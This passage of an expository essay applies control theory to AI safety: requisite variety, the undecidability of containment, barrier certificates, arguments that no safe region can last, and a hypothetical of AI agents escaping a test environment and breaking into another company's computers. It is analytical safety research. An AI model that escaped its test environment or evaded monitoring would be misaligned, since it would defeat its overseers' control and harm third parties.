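- 0.8 when it is 14 to 20 degrees

The law still applies to the larger target. With only two settings, the heater could deal with at most 14 of the 21 outdoor temperatures.

A regulator with the minimum number of responses can still fail, because they also have to be the right ones. Suppose the disturbances are the numbers from 0 to 99 and the regulator adds a number of its choice, wrapping around to 0 after 99. If the acceptable outcomes are 0 to 19, the responses 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 are enough. If the 20 acceptable outcomes are instead the even numbers from 0 to 38, the regulator needs six responses, because each response handles 20 disturbances that are either all even or all odd, and each group of 50 requires three responses.

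The formula also assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A combination lock violates this assumption because every wrong combination leaves the door shut, so the lock needs only one response to all of them. If up to m disturbances can lead to the same outcome under one response, the minimum number of responses is divided by m. Engineers can therefore reduce the variety of responses they need by making disturbances harmless, for example with insulation or a physical barrier.

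According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the proof of the law assumes perfect information and infinite speed. These assumptions favour the regulator, so a real regulator may fail even when it has enough responses.

The law supports Yampolskiy's pessimism if an AI can create new disturbances faster than people can add responses. With 20 acceptable outcomes, a million disturbances require at least 50,000 responses. If the number of acceptable outcomes grows in proportion to the number of disturbances, five responses may still be enough. The number of responses people need therefore depends on how many of the AI's possible actions are harmful under each response, not just on how many actions are possible.

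Yampolskiy also derives a dilemma from the law. He argues that a superintelligence would need great creativity to deal safely with the variety of the real world, but that limiting its creative outputs would remove the variety it needs. A safety filter can avoid this dilemma in principle by blocking an output only in states where that output is dangerous. The heater setting of 3.6 is necessary when it is 3 degrees outdoors, but would heat the room to 33 degrees when it is 15 outdoors. Blocking that setting only on warm days leaves the heater with all the responses it needs. A filter for a superintelligence would have to recognize which outputs are dangerous in which states, and people may lack the knowledge to build one.

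Ashby did not regard his law as a reason to give up. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he compares it with the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to rule out things such as perpetual motion but proved very valuable to engineers.

### Does every regulator need a model?

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved the good regulator theorem, which is usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Yampolskiy uses it to argue that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one.

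Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other regulator makes the outcomes vary less. Their theorem makes the narrower claim that the simplest optimal regulators always choose the same response when the system is in the same state. "Model" means only this correspondence between states and responses, and several states may share a response. A table of the correct heater setting for each outdoor temperature is a sufficient model for holding a room at 21 degrees.

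Brcic and Yampolskiy stress that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and they suggest extending it to regulators that are merely good enough. In the heated room, a fixed heater setting of 3.2 keeps the temperature between 18 and 24 degrees whenever it is 2 to 8 degrees outdoors. The heater does not respond to the outdoor temperature, so it is not a model of that temperature in Conant and Ashby's sense. Over a wider outdoor range, such as 0 to 20 degrees, no single setting is enough, and the regulator has to distinguish at least roughly between cold and warm weather.

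Optimality in this sense does not imply safety either. A heater that keeps the room at exactly 30 degrees produces no variation in the outcome, but the room stays outside K.

The designer may need a model even if the regulator does not. To work out that a setting of 3.2 would be safe, someone had to know how quickly the room loses heat. Yampolskiy's concern therefore still applies in a weaker form. To prove that a superintelligence stays in K, people would need to know enough about it to bound its effects, though they would not need to reproduce its reasoning.

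He also quotes Ashby on regulators that receive information about disturbances only through their own errors. Such a regulator cannot be perfect, because if it kept the error at zero, it would receive no information about the disturbances.

For example, suppose a thermostat sets the heater to 3.2 when the room is at 21 degrees and adds 1 for every degree below that. When it is 5 degrees outdoors, the room stays at 21. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 0, the room settles at about 20.2 degrees, because the extra heat requires an error of about 0.8 degrees. A more advanced thermostat could bring the room back to 21 over time, but only after an error had occurred. Ashby's argument rules out keeping the error at zero at every moment, but K allows errors of up to 3 degrees.

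### How much information a controller needs

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd derived a limit on how much feedback can reduce uncertainty about a system's state. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of n states has an entropy of log₂ n. Each bit of information that a controller gathers lets it reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

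Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of 100 states, giving it an entropy of about 6.64 bits, and the controller can't reduce this entropy without measurements. To bring the system into one particular state with certainty, the controller needs at least 6.64 bits of information. If any of 20 states is acceptable, up to log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, of uncertainty may remain, so the minimum falls to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. This matches the five responses that Ashby's law requires.

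A controller may need even less information if the system settles by itself. With the heater fixed at 3.2 and 5 degrees outdoors, a room that starts between 20 and 22 degrees moves towards 21. The range of possible temperatures halves every 3.5 hours, which reduces the uncertainty by one bit without any measurement. When x' = x + u, uncertainty grows instead, and Yao's result of 1.44 bits per time unit is the information needed to offset that growth.

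Like the good regulator theorem, the bound concerns uncertainty and not safety directly. A system that has certainly failed has no uncertainty left, and one that moves unpredictably within K may still be safe.

The bound matters for AI because people can read and understand only a limited amount of information in a given time. If an AI acts thousands of times a second and its errors grow, human overseers may not be able to keep up. They could use faster automatic monitors, but would then have to ensure the monitors are reliable. Whether overseers of an advanced AI face this problem depends on how quickly its behavior drifts out of the acceptable region when nobody intervenes, so the bound does not show that they always do.

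### Whether partial safety is enough

Yampolskiy could accept these points and still reject the weaker goal, because he holds that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. His proofs therefore concern safety and control with 100 per cent certainty. A failure rate of one in a million uses may be excellent for a lift, but it could be too high if a single failure would kill everyone.

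Viability meets this standard in theory, since it requires that the system never leave K. But the objection applies to the evidence that a real system will stay in K, because a proof of invariance covers that system only if the proof's assumptions hold for it. When the Segway fell over in the test without its filter, the researchers could pick it up and try again. People might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence, so they would need far better evidence for their assumptions before relying on such a proof.

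However, Yampolskiy does not always treat safety as all or nothing. He writes that people could trade some of an AI's capability for control, and that such a system could be very beneficial while presenting "only a limited degree of risk". In von Wendt and Ellen's summary, his paper concludes that AI may never be 100 per cent safe but that people can make it safer in proportion to their efforts. If so, it is worth trying to keep an AI in an acceptable region with a small remaining risk, even if certainty is impossible. Whether that risk is small enough to justify building the AI depends on what people would gain by building it and what they could lose.

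## Limits on deciding and computing safe sets

Staying in K can require less of a system than full controllability and still be harder to check. A short calculation, Kalman's rank test, determines whether a linear system is fully controllable, but no general procedure can determine whether only slightly more complicated systems stay in a given region.

### A computer inside a piecewise-linear system

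The proof uses Turing machines, which are a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine reads a symbol, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head one cell left or right, and switches to a new internal state. It stops when it reaches a halting state.

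Whether a machine will halt on a given input is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every machine and every input. If a program H could, someone could write a program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H's prediction would be wrong.

Two numbers, x and y, are enough to store everything about a Turing machine. Suppose the symbols are 0 (blank), 1 and 2. The whole-number part of x is the internal state, and its decimals are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first. The decimals of y are the symbol under the head and those to its right. For example, x = 3.12 and y = 0.21 mean that the machine is in state 3 and reads a 2. If its rule is then to write 1, move right and switch to state 5, the new values are x = 5.112 and y = 0.1. The formulas for this step are

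next x = 5 + (1 + x − 3)/10
next y = 10y − 2

Both formulas are affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Every combination of internal state and symbols has formulas of this kind and its own rectangle in the plane. The machine is therefore a system with two state variables and finitely many regions, each with its own affine rule.

Let the halting state have the number 0, and let K be the set of states with x ≥ 1. The system leaves K if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decides, for any such system, whether it stays in K would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

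Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) proved in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that piecewise-linear systems with two variables can carry out any computation. Systems with one variable need more complex rules to do so. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) describe in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* a system with three variables and fewer than 800 regions for which no algorithm can tell from the starting state whether the trajectory will ever reach zero, and so leave K, which here is every state except zero. They also describe a neural network of about 1,000 units with the same property. Therefore, even someone who knows a system's equations exactly cannot always determine whether it is safe.

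These systems have no inputs, but allowing inputs does not make the general problem easier, because it still includes systems whose inputs have no effect. Full controllability is no easier to decide here. According to Blondel and Tsitsiklis, no algorithm can decide for every piecewise-linear system with 49 variables and two regions whether inputs can bring every state to zero.

### What a computation can confirm

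If a system is going to leave K, a simulation will show this in finite time. But a simulation can't confirm that a system will stay in K forever, because a system still in K after a million steps may leave later.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) discusses very small Turing machines. One machine with five internal states halts after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but at the time nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine started on a blank tape halts after more steps than that. The collaborators had to prove that the remaining machines never halt, because no amount of simulation would have been enough.

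A barrier certificate can prove that a system stays in K. If every safe system had a certificate of some checkable kind, running two programs side by side would decide safety. One would simulate the system and stop if it left K, while the other would go through all possible certificates of that kind and stop if it found a valid one. One of the two would always stop. Since deciding safety is impossible, some safe systems have no certificate of that kind.

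The deletion algorithm for the viability kernel has a similar limitation because it approximates the kernel only from the outside. A controller needs an inner approximation, which contains only states from which it can keep the system in K. No method provides a close inner approximation for all systems.

### Deciding whether a program will harm people

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem directly to AI. They define a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives data D about the world and acts on the results. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever R would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Their proof has five steps:

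1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because T only changes its own tape.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I and, if T halts, carries out a procedure that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people exactly if T halts.
5. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. No program can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

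To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every Turing machine, that D can contain any input to such a machine, and that R has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The proof is valid, but its definition of containment requires a strategy that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. Safety requires only that no harmful program runs. A strategy that blocks every program is safe but useless. A better one runs a program only if a computer proves within an hour that the program is harmless. This strategy will block some harmless programs, but if the proofs are correct, it will never run a harmful one.

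The strategy in the proof also has to decide before the program starts. A monitor could instead let HaltHarm run and block the harmful procedure if the program reaches it, without knowing in advance whether T halts. This works only if the monitor recognizes the harmful step and can still prevent the harm at that point. If the AI's earlier actions have taken the world out of the viability kernel, blocking the harmful step is too late.

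Real computers have finite memory, so a program that receives no new input must eventually halt or repeat a state. This makes its behavior decidable in principle, but Blondel and Tsitsiklis note that the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of variables. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that this theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. But Fox also argues that no machine, however intelligent, can compute what Turing machines cannot. This would mean that even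 a superintelligent checker could not answer an undecidable safety question in every case.

### Building a system that people can prove safe

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a different reply, which Yampolskiy quotes. Russell says that if people were handed a finished, highly intelligent machine and had to work out how to control it, "we would be toast". But he argues that they don't have to control an arbitrary machine, because they can design one with the safety properties they want. Yampolskiy himself notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs.

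For example, suppose an AI program sets the heater in the room, where K runs from 18 to 24 degrees and it is 5 degrees outdoors. A limiter between the program and the heater raises any setting below 2.6 to 2.6 and lowers any setting above 3.8 to 3.8. The temperature then can't fall at 18 degrees or rise at 24, so the room stays in K whatever settings the program chooses. The proof uses only the limiter and the equation for the room, so it holds even if no one can predict any of the program's outputs, provided the program can affect the room only through the heater.

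Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate a reply of this kind. They point out that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has the desired properties, works only for restricted programs and inputs, for example in train scheduling. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. The limiter works with any program, so it avoids the first restriction, but it depends on a simple equation for what each heater setting does. Nobody has such an equation for the effects of a medical recommendation or a piece of software. Fox thinks proofs are possible for some particular systems and traits, such as people's ability to switch a machine off.

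Yampolskiy accepts Russell's reply in theory but expects that the first general AI will not be designed with safety in mind. He estimates from workshop attendance that safety-minded researchers have at most a 9 per cent chance of building it first, and concludes that there is about a 91 per cent chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI. He also says that many AI researchers doubt the risks, and that some try to build AI by copying brains or simulating evolution. Russell says such methods guarantee that people won't understand the result.

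Even if the estimate of who builds the AI were right, the AI might not be arbitrary. Researchers who don't think about safety still choose an architecture and a training method, and these may leave some properties provable. But safety-minded researchers who use the same methods as everyone else may produce a system about which they can prove very little. Yampolskiy would need to estimate how likely the first general AI is to have a structure that allows a safety proof, and that probability could be higher or lower than 9 per cent.

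### When small errors do not change the answer

Many undecidability proofs depend on systems that are right on the border between safe and unsafe. Suppose x' = x² + c, the system starts at x = −0.5, and K is the set of states with x ≤ 1. Whether the system stays in K depends on c:

| c | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | x leaves K after about 28 time units |
| 0.0001 | x leaves K after about 311 time units |
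| 0 | x rises towards 0 and stays in K |
| −0.01 | x settles at −0.1 and stays in K |

With c = 0, the system is safe, but any constant upward push, however small, would make it fail. A calculation with rounding errors cannot distinguish this case from one with a tiny positive c. With c = −0.01, the system stays safe under pushes smaller than 0.01, so a calculation with errors below 0.01 can prove it safe.

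Neumann (2025) notes in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems* that undecidability results usually come from such borderline cases. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms that work in all robust cases, where small enough changes to the system do not change the answer. They define this goal in several ways that are generally not equivalent.

A problem is quasi-decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer in every robust case but may run forever in the others. In the example, such an algorithm would finish for every c except 0. Stefan Ratschan proved a result of this kind for the safety of non-linear hybrid systems, which switch between different modes of motion.

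An algorithm based on δ-decidability, a concept developed by Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke, always finishes. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and the algorithm reports either that the system is safe or that a change of at most δ could make it unsafe. If both are true, it may report either. For c = 0 and δ = 0.001, it may therefore flag a safe system, but an engineer would hardly want to rely on so small a margin. Every variable must stay within fixed bounds, so if time is a variable, the result covers only a limited period.

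Robustness also helps in computing viability kernels. A computer can approximate from the inside a smaller set of states from which the controller can stay in K despite small errors. For hybrid systems, however, Collins (2011) shows that it is generally impossible to approximate a system's evolution from both the inside and the outside. It is possible when no trajectory grazes the set of states where the system switches modes or hits a corner of that set. For example, if a second heater switches on when the room falls to 18 degrees, and the temperature falls to exactly 18 before rising again, an arbitrarily small error can change whether the heater switches on.

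Robustness does not always make safety decidable either. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations can robustly simulate Turing machines* (2021) describes smooth systems with one or two variables that can carry out any computation despite small perturbations. In the encoding with x and y, the hundredth cell to the left of the head is stored in the hundredth decimal of x, so an error of 10^−10 can destroy all information beyond about the tenth cell. Unbounded variables can instead store the tape as ever larger whole numbers, which small errors do not affect. The lecture slides *Continuous robust simulation of Turing machines on low-dimensional dynamical systems* (2023) list negative results on robust simulation in bounded regions, so a robust safety question is easier to decide when K is bounded.

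### The cost of a grid

Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve. Methods that compute a viability kernel on a grid have to store and update a value for every cell. With 100 points per dimension, the number of cells grows as follows:

| State variables | Cells | Time for one pass at a million cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6 | 1 second |
| 6 | 10^12 | 12 days |
| 8 | 10^16 | 317 years |

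The algorithm usually needs many passes. At one byte per cell, the grid with six variables takes up a terabyte. Each additional variable multiplies the work by 100, so faster computers help little. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The three-variable grid for the Segway was manageable, but a model of a robot arm with six joints has 12 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and its grid would have 10^24 cells.

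Engineers can replace the grid with a learned approximation, such as a neural network, but *Safe operation region estimation and certification* points out that classical reachability methods cannot formally certify the approximation.

### Finding and checking certificates

A barrier certificate avoids the grid. It is often easier to check than to find, because checking it only requires testing a few inequalities for one function, while finding it means searching through infinitely many functions. If the system, its sets and the certificate are described by polynomials, an algorithm can always check the certificate, because Alfred Tarski showed that statements about polynomial inequalities in real numbers are decidable. The check can still be slow. Blondel and Tsitsiklis give a bound on the number of operations that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

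Sum-of-squares programming searches for polynomial certificates. Suppose

x' = −x + y
y' = −y

and the proposed certificate is B = x² + y² − 1. Its rate of change is

B' = −2x² + 2xy − 2y² = −[x² + y² + (x − y)²]

The expression in square brackets is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and B never increases. In general, the coefficients of B are unknowns, and the computer searches for values that make all the required expressions sums of squares. This is a convex optimization problem, for which efficient methods exist. But the number of coefficients grows quickly, from 210 for a polynomial of degree 4 in 6 variables to 10,626 for one in 20 variables. The method can also miss valid certificates, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

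Neural methods train a network to meet the barrier conditions at sample points. An SMT solver then looks for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, that state becomes a new training example. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate. Networks can represent more functions than low-degree polynomials, but their training can be unstable and their certificates are harder to interpret.

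*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can propose certificates. The benchmark contains 100 systems with one to eight variables, 68 of which need a controller as well as a certificate. The framework retrieves a similar solved problem from a database and asks the model for a certificate and, if needed, a controller. It tests the proposal at 5,000 sample points and then passes it to an SMT solver. If the proposal fails, the model receives feedback and tries again, for up to five main rounds with up to four refinements each, or at most 25 proposals.

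| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Using Claude Sonnet 4, the framework solved 49 problems with the first proposal and another 41 with later proposals made after feedback. The ten unsolved problems had complicated dynamics, including combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. The model found no suitable certificate for some of them, and the solvers ran out of time on others.

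Some of the solved problems are easy. In one, each step swaps the two variables, up to sign, and divides them by 100. The model produced B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, which can be checked by hand. B is at most −0.0375 at the starting states and at least 0.0625 at the unsafe ones, and it decreases at every step because both variables shrink. Taheri and colleagues compare their framework only with a single prompt, so the results do not show whether it outperforms sum-of-squares or neural methods. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

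An unreliable language model can be useful for this task because a wrong proposal wastes time but does not make an unsafe system pass a correct check. But the framework also uses a language model to choose the solver and prepare the conditions for it, sometimes replacing functions with Taylor approximations. If the model makes a mistake here, or nobody bounds the approximation error, the solver may correctly prove a statement about a different system. A guarantee for the original system also requires checking that the prepared conditions match it.

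## Arguments that no safe region can be held for ever

The philosopher Forrest Landry and his student Remmelt Ellen argue that no viable region exists for an advanced AI, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can find or certify one. In their view, any AI that can maintain itself without people will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever its designers intended. The essay series *Substrate Needs Convergence*, named after their theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

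*Limits to Control* defines an AI as safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range that humans need to survive. This choice of the safe set K is permissive, since it does not require freedom, prosperity or obedience. The paper also uses Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition of control, which does not require reaching every state. The reply that safety requires less than full controllability therefore does not answer the paper's argument.

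In terms of viability theory, Landry and Ellen claim that the viability kernel is empty once a self-sustaining AI exists. A world without such an AI may still be viable, in which case building one is the point of no return. In theory they want safety to last forever, but for practical purposes *Limits to Control* requires hundreds of years, and Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, requires more than a thousand.

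### The argument in nine steps

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, summarizes the argument with Ellen's help:

1. No system can completely sense, model and control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. As a result, some of its parts will act in ways that favour growth more than the AI intended.
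4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life.

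Petillo claims only that this is plausible, although he notes that some researchers consider it provable.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since sensors miss things and models simplify. Petillo adds that the errors grow when an AI acts on the whole world. How much this matters depends on whether the errors cancel out. In a gas, the motions of the atoms average out, so a physicist can predict the pressure without following any single atom. But when three bodies orbit one another, small errors grow exponentially and ruin any long-term forecast.

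However, a system can be unpredictable and still stay in K. Take the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x)

When x is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x), small errors in x double at each step on average, so a difference of one in a million between two starting values grows to a large part of the range from 0 to 1 within about 20 steps. But if x starts in that range, it never leaves, because 4x(1 − x) is between 0 and 1 whenever x is. Similarly, unforeseen effects can make the world uninhabitable only if they also push it in a harmful direction.

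### Selection against correction

Selection is supposed to provide that direction, because parts that happen to promote their own upkeep and copying become more common. Petillo compares these parts to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most cancer cells, but a few survive and kill the host. He leaves open whether an AI would be better or worse at suppressing such parts than the human body is at suppressing cancer.

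Ellen and several readers agree that the fifth step is the crux. A simple model shows what it claims. Let y be the share of the machinery that grows at the expense of the AI's original goals. Unintended changes add to y at a rate m, its advantage in copying makes it grow at a rate s, and the AI's control system removes it at a rate r. While y is small,

y' = m + (s − r)y

Suppose unintended changes affect 0.01 per cent of the machinery per day and s is 2 per cent per day. If the control system removes the growing parts at a rate r of 5 per cent per day, y settles at about 0.33 per cent. If r is only 1 per cent per day, y passes 10 per cent after 240 days and continues to rise. Variation and selection occur in both cases, so they do not determine whether y stays low. The fifth step amounts to the claim that s exceeds r for every possible control system.

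Ellen's main reason is that a control system can correct only what it can detect, model and evaluate, while selection acts on any physical effect that helps a part to persist. In the model, if only one in a thousand of the unintended changes escapes detection completely, r is zero for the parts with those changes. These parts start from almost nothing, but make up more than 10 per cent of the machinery after about 500 days.

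On the other hand, parts that grow need energy and materials. A control system that cannot recognize a harmful part may still detect that a factory is using too much electricity. Landry and Ellen would have to show that some harmful parts go undetected by all such measurements until it is too late to remove them. Petillo says that proving the fifth step is beyond the scope of his essay. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, Ellen replied without giving one, saying that people would first have to spend time understanding the argument's overall shape, which may be true.

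Another reader objected that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups that stop small errors from compounding. A defender of the argument replied that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight despite the safety procedures of both the company and its regulator. This shows that procedures can fail, but one failure is little evidence of how rare failures can become.

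Redundancy can make errors very rare. If three computers each give a wrong answer once in a thousand times, independently, a majority vote is wrong about three times in a million. This works only if each computer is reliable enough. If each is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong 65 per cent of the time. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has debated the argument with Landry, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that AI might cross such a threshold, after which redundancy could make it enormously more reliable.

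According to a reply in the discussion of *The convergent dynamic we missed*, methods for correcting flipped bits do not extend to problems such as computer viruses, the false outputs of neural networks or the combined effects of automated factories. This has some merit, because a flipped bit has a known correct value, but a system that learns something new has no record of what it should have learned. Copies of the same neural network also tend to make the same mistakes. However, showing that one method is insufficient does not show that every method must be.

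One reader suggested that an AI that cares about people would foresee what it was going to become and shut itself down. A defender replied that the AI might have other goals, or might stop caring about people if it concluded that lasting alignment was impossible. This reply does not show that the kernel is empty, because if the AI can shut down while the Earth is still habitable, some input keeps the world in K. The remaining danger is that the AI will not choose that input, which is an alignment problem.

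### A barrier between machines and living things

Making computer chips involves temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to humans. People can live nearby if the heat and chemicals are kept inside, as they already do near furnaces and chemical plants, but Landry argues that such a separation cannot last.

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of a dialogue by Landry, argues that only the machines would be strong enough to maintain the barrier that permanent safety would require. They would have no reason to maintain it, because people would have nothing to trade with machines that outperformed them at physical and intellectual work and had no interest in human reproduction. The barrier would also have to stay perfect forever, because a single hole could let through machinery that copies itself until it has consumed all life.

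A reader objected that this only restates the alignment problem, because an AI needs payment only if its designers have not made it care about people. The reply was that alignment depends on similar metabolisms, so beings with different physical needs drift apart over time. That would make alignment harder to maintain, but it would not follow that nothing could counteract the drift.

Also, a single hole is fatal only if whatever comes through multiplies faster than people, or machines that protect them, can remove it. This is again a comparison of s and r.

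### How small risks add up

A reader of *The Control Problem*, an essay by Ellen, suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor that would stay almost free of corruption until the end of the universe. Whether "almost" is good enough depends on how the remaining risk changes over time. A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that its argument relies on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens, but Petillo replied that it does not.

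If the risk is constant, failure is certain in the long run. With a failure chance of one in a million per step, the chance of surviving n steps is

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance of survival is about 37 per cent after a million steps and less than one in 20,000 after ten million, and it continues to fall towards zero.

A system can carry some risk at every step and still have a chance of never failing. Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances add up to two in a million, so the chance of ever failing is at most that. In general, if the steps are independent and none is certain to fail, the system has a positive chance of never failing exactly when the sum of the failure chances is finite.

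| Chance of failure at step k | Chance of surviving a million steps | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 37% | 0 |
| 1/(k + 1) | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1/(k + 1)² | 50% | 50% |

If the chance of failing at step k is 1/(k + 1), it shrinks towards zero too slowly to prevent failure, and the system is still certain to fail eventually. If the steps are not independent, the same rule applies to the chance of failing at each step given that the system has survived until then.

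*Survival Strategies* (2008) shows how adding copies can reduce the risk fast enough for data to have a chance of lasting forever. Suppose someone stores data on one hard drive in the first year, adds another every year and replaces any that fail. If each drive has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all n drives fail in year n is 0.1ⁿ, and the data have an 89 per cent chance of lasting forever. But if a fault in the copying software could destroy all the copies at once, and the chance of this stayed the same every year, the data would eventually be lost however many drives there were.

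Whether a self-sustaining AI can stay in a safe region for ever depends on how quickly the risk falls as people or the AI itself learn from mistakes. If errors grow with the scale of the AI's actions, as Petillo expects, the risk may rise instead. No such AI exists, so nobody can measure the trend.

Uncertainty about a design is different from a risk that recurs at every step. Suppose a design is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step. Its chance of surviving forever is 50 per cent, because a safe design stays safe however long it runs.

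### Disturbances without an upper limit

Many models assume that disturbances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large disturbances are rare but no size is impossible. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example

next x = u + d

where K runs from −1 to 1 and d has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best input is u = 0, but even then x leaves K with a probability of about 32 per cent at each step. The chance of staying in K for ten steps is about 2 per cent.

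Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, explain that a large enough disturbance will eventually push the system out of any bounded region in a single step. The robust kernel is therefore empty. If disturbances are typically smaller, failure takes longer but is still certain.

This certainty can matter little in practice. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.2, the chance of leaving K within a million steps is about 44 per cent. If it is 0.1 and each step takes one second, the average time until failure is about two million billion years. The system would probably fail long before then for a reason the model leaves out.

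The result also assumes that K is bounded and that the disturbances do not become smaller over time. Suppose instead that K contains every x ≥ 0 and the controller can add 1 at each step:

next x = x + 1 + d

If d again has a standard deviation of 1 and x starts at 5, the chance of ever leaving K is less than one in 20,000, because x tends to keep moving away from the boundary. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) covers both bounded and unbounded safe regions. Human survival requires temperature, oxygen and other conditions to stay within bounded ranges, so they can't keep moving away from the boundary, but it might be possible to make the disturbances smaller.

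### Guarantees for a limited time

When permanent safety cannot be achieved, engineers bound the probability that the system leaves K within a fixed number of steps. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) describes how to calculate such a bound for an existing controller and how to design a controller that meets a chosen bound.

The basic method uses a barrier function h with a maximum of, say, 1. Suppose h starts at 0.99 and falls by at most 0.0001 per step on average. After 100 steps, the average of 1 − h is at most 0.02. Since 1 − h is never negative, the probability that it exceeds 1, which means h is below zero, is at most 2 per cent. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that h falls below zero at any time during the 100 steps. After 9,900 steps the bound reaches 100 per cent and is no longer useful.

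Cosner and colleagues obtain tighter limits with Freedman's inequality, which also accounts for how much individual steps vary. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from a cliff and can never be more than 20 metres away. On average its distance does not shrink, the standard deviation of each step is at most 0.2 metres, and no step brings it more than 1 metre closer than expected. Over 100 steps, the basic method shows that the chance of a fall is at most 50 per cent, while Freedman's inequality shows that it is at most about 0.05 per cent. A worst-case analysis could guarantee safety for only ten steps, because 11 bad steps in a row could take the robot over the edge.

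Such guarantees could also be useful for AI. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over the thousand years in Ellen's definition, the yearly risk would have to be at most about one in 100,000. But a guarantee might only need to last until people reach a safer state, just as the boat only has to stay out of the rapids until it returns to harbour.

But a system can meet such a guarantee and still be outside the viability kernel, like the foundation with 1,900 euros. A designer therefore also has to check that the system will be in a viable state when the guarantee ends.

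### What an escape from a test environment would show

Suppose a developer tests several hundred AI agents in an environment it believes is isolated, and the agents escape and break into another company's computers. Any safety proof that assumed isolation would then be valid for the developer's model of the system but not for the real system. If many agents took part, the developer could also no longer assume that they fail independently, so using some agents to check the others might add little protection.

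Such an escape would be much weaker evidence that permanent safety is impossible. The agents would still depend on computers and electricity that people provide, so they would not be the self-sustaining machinery that Landry and Ellen describe. They would have left a test environment, not the range of conditions in which humans can survive. The failure of one control system also would not show that every possible one fails.

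How quickly the developer noticed the escape would matter too. If the agents could copy themselves and doubled in number every day, a developer who took a week to notice would face 128 times as many agents as had escaped.

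## Safe-set methods tried on language models and agents

The systems discussed so far have short equations and a clearly defined acceptable region K. A language model has neither, because its exact calculations involve billions of numbers and nobody can list all harmful texts. To apply a barrier function or a viability kernel to a language model, researchers must choose what to treat as its state, what counts as a step, and which states are acceptable.

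### Text generation as a dynamical system

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one of them, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. If x is the text so far and u is the chosen token, then

next x = x followed by u

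The text is a state in Kalman's sense because it contains everything the model needs to calculate the probabilities of what comes next.

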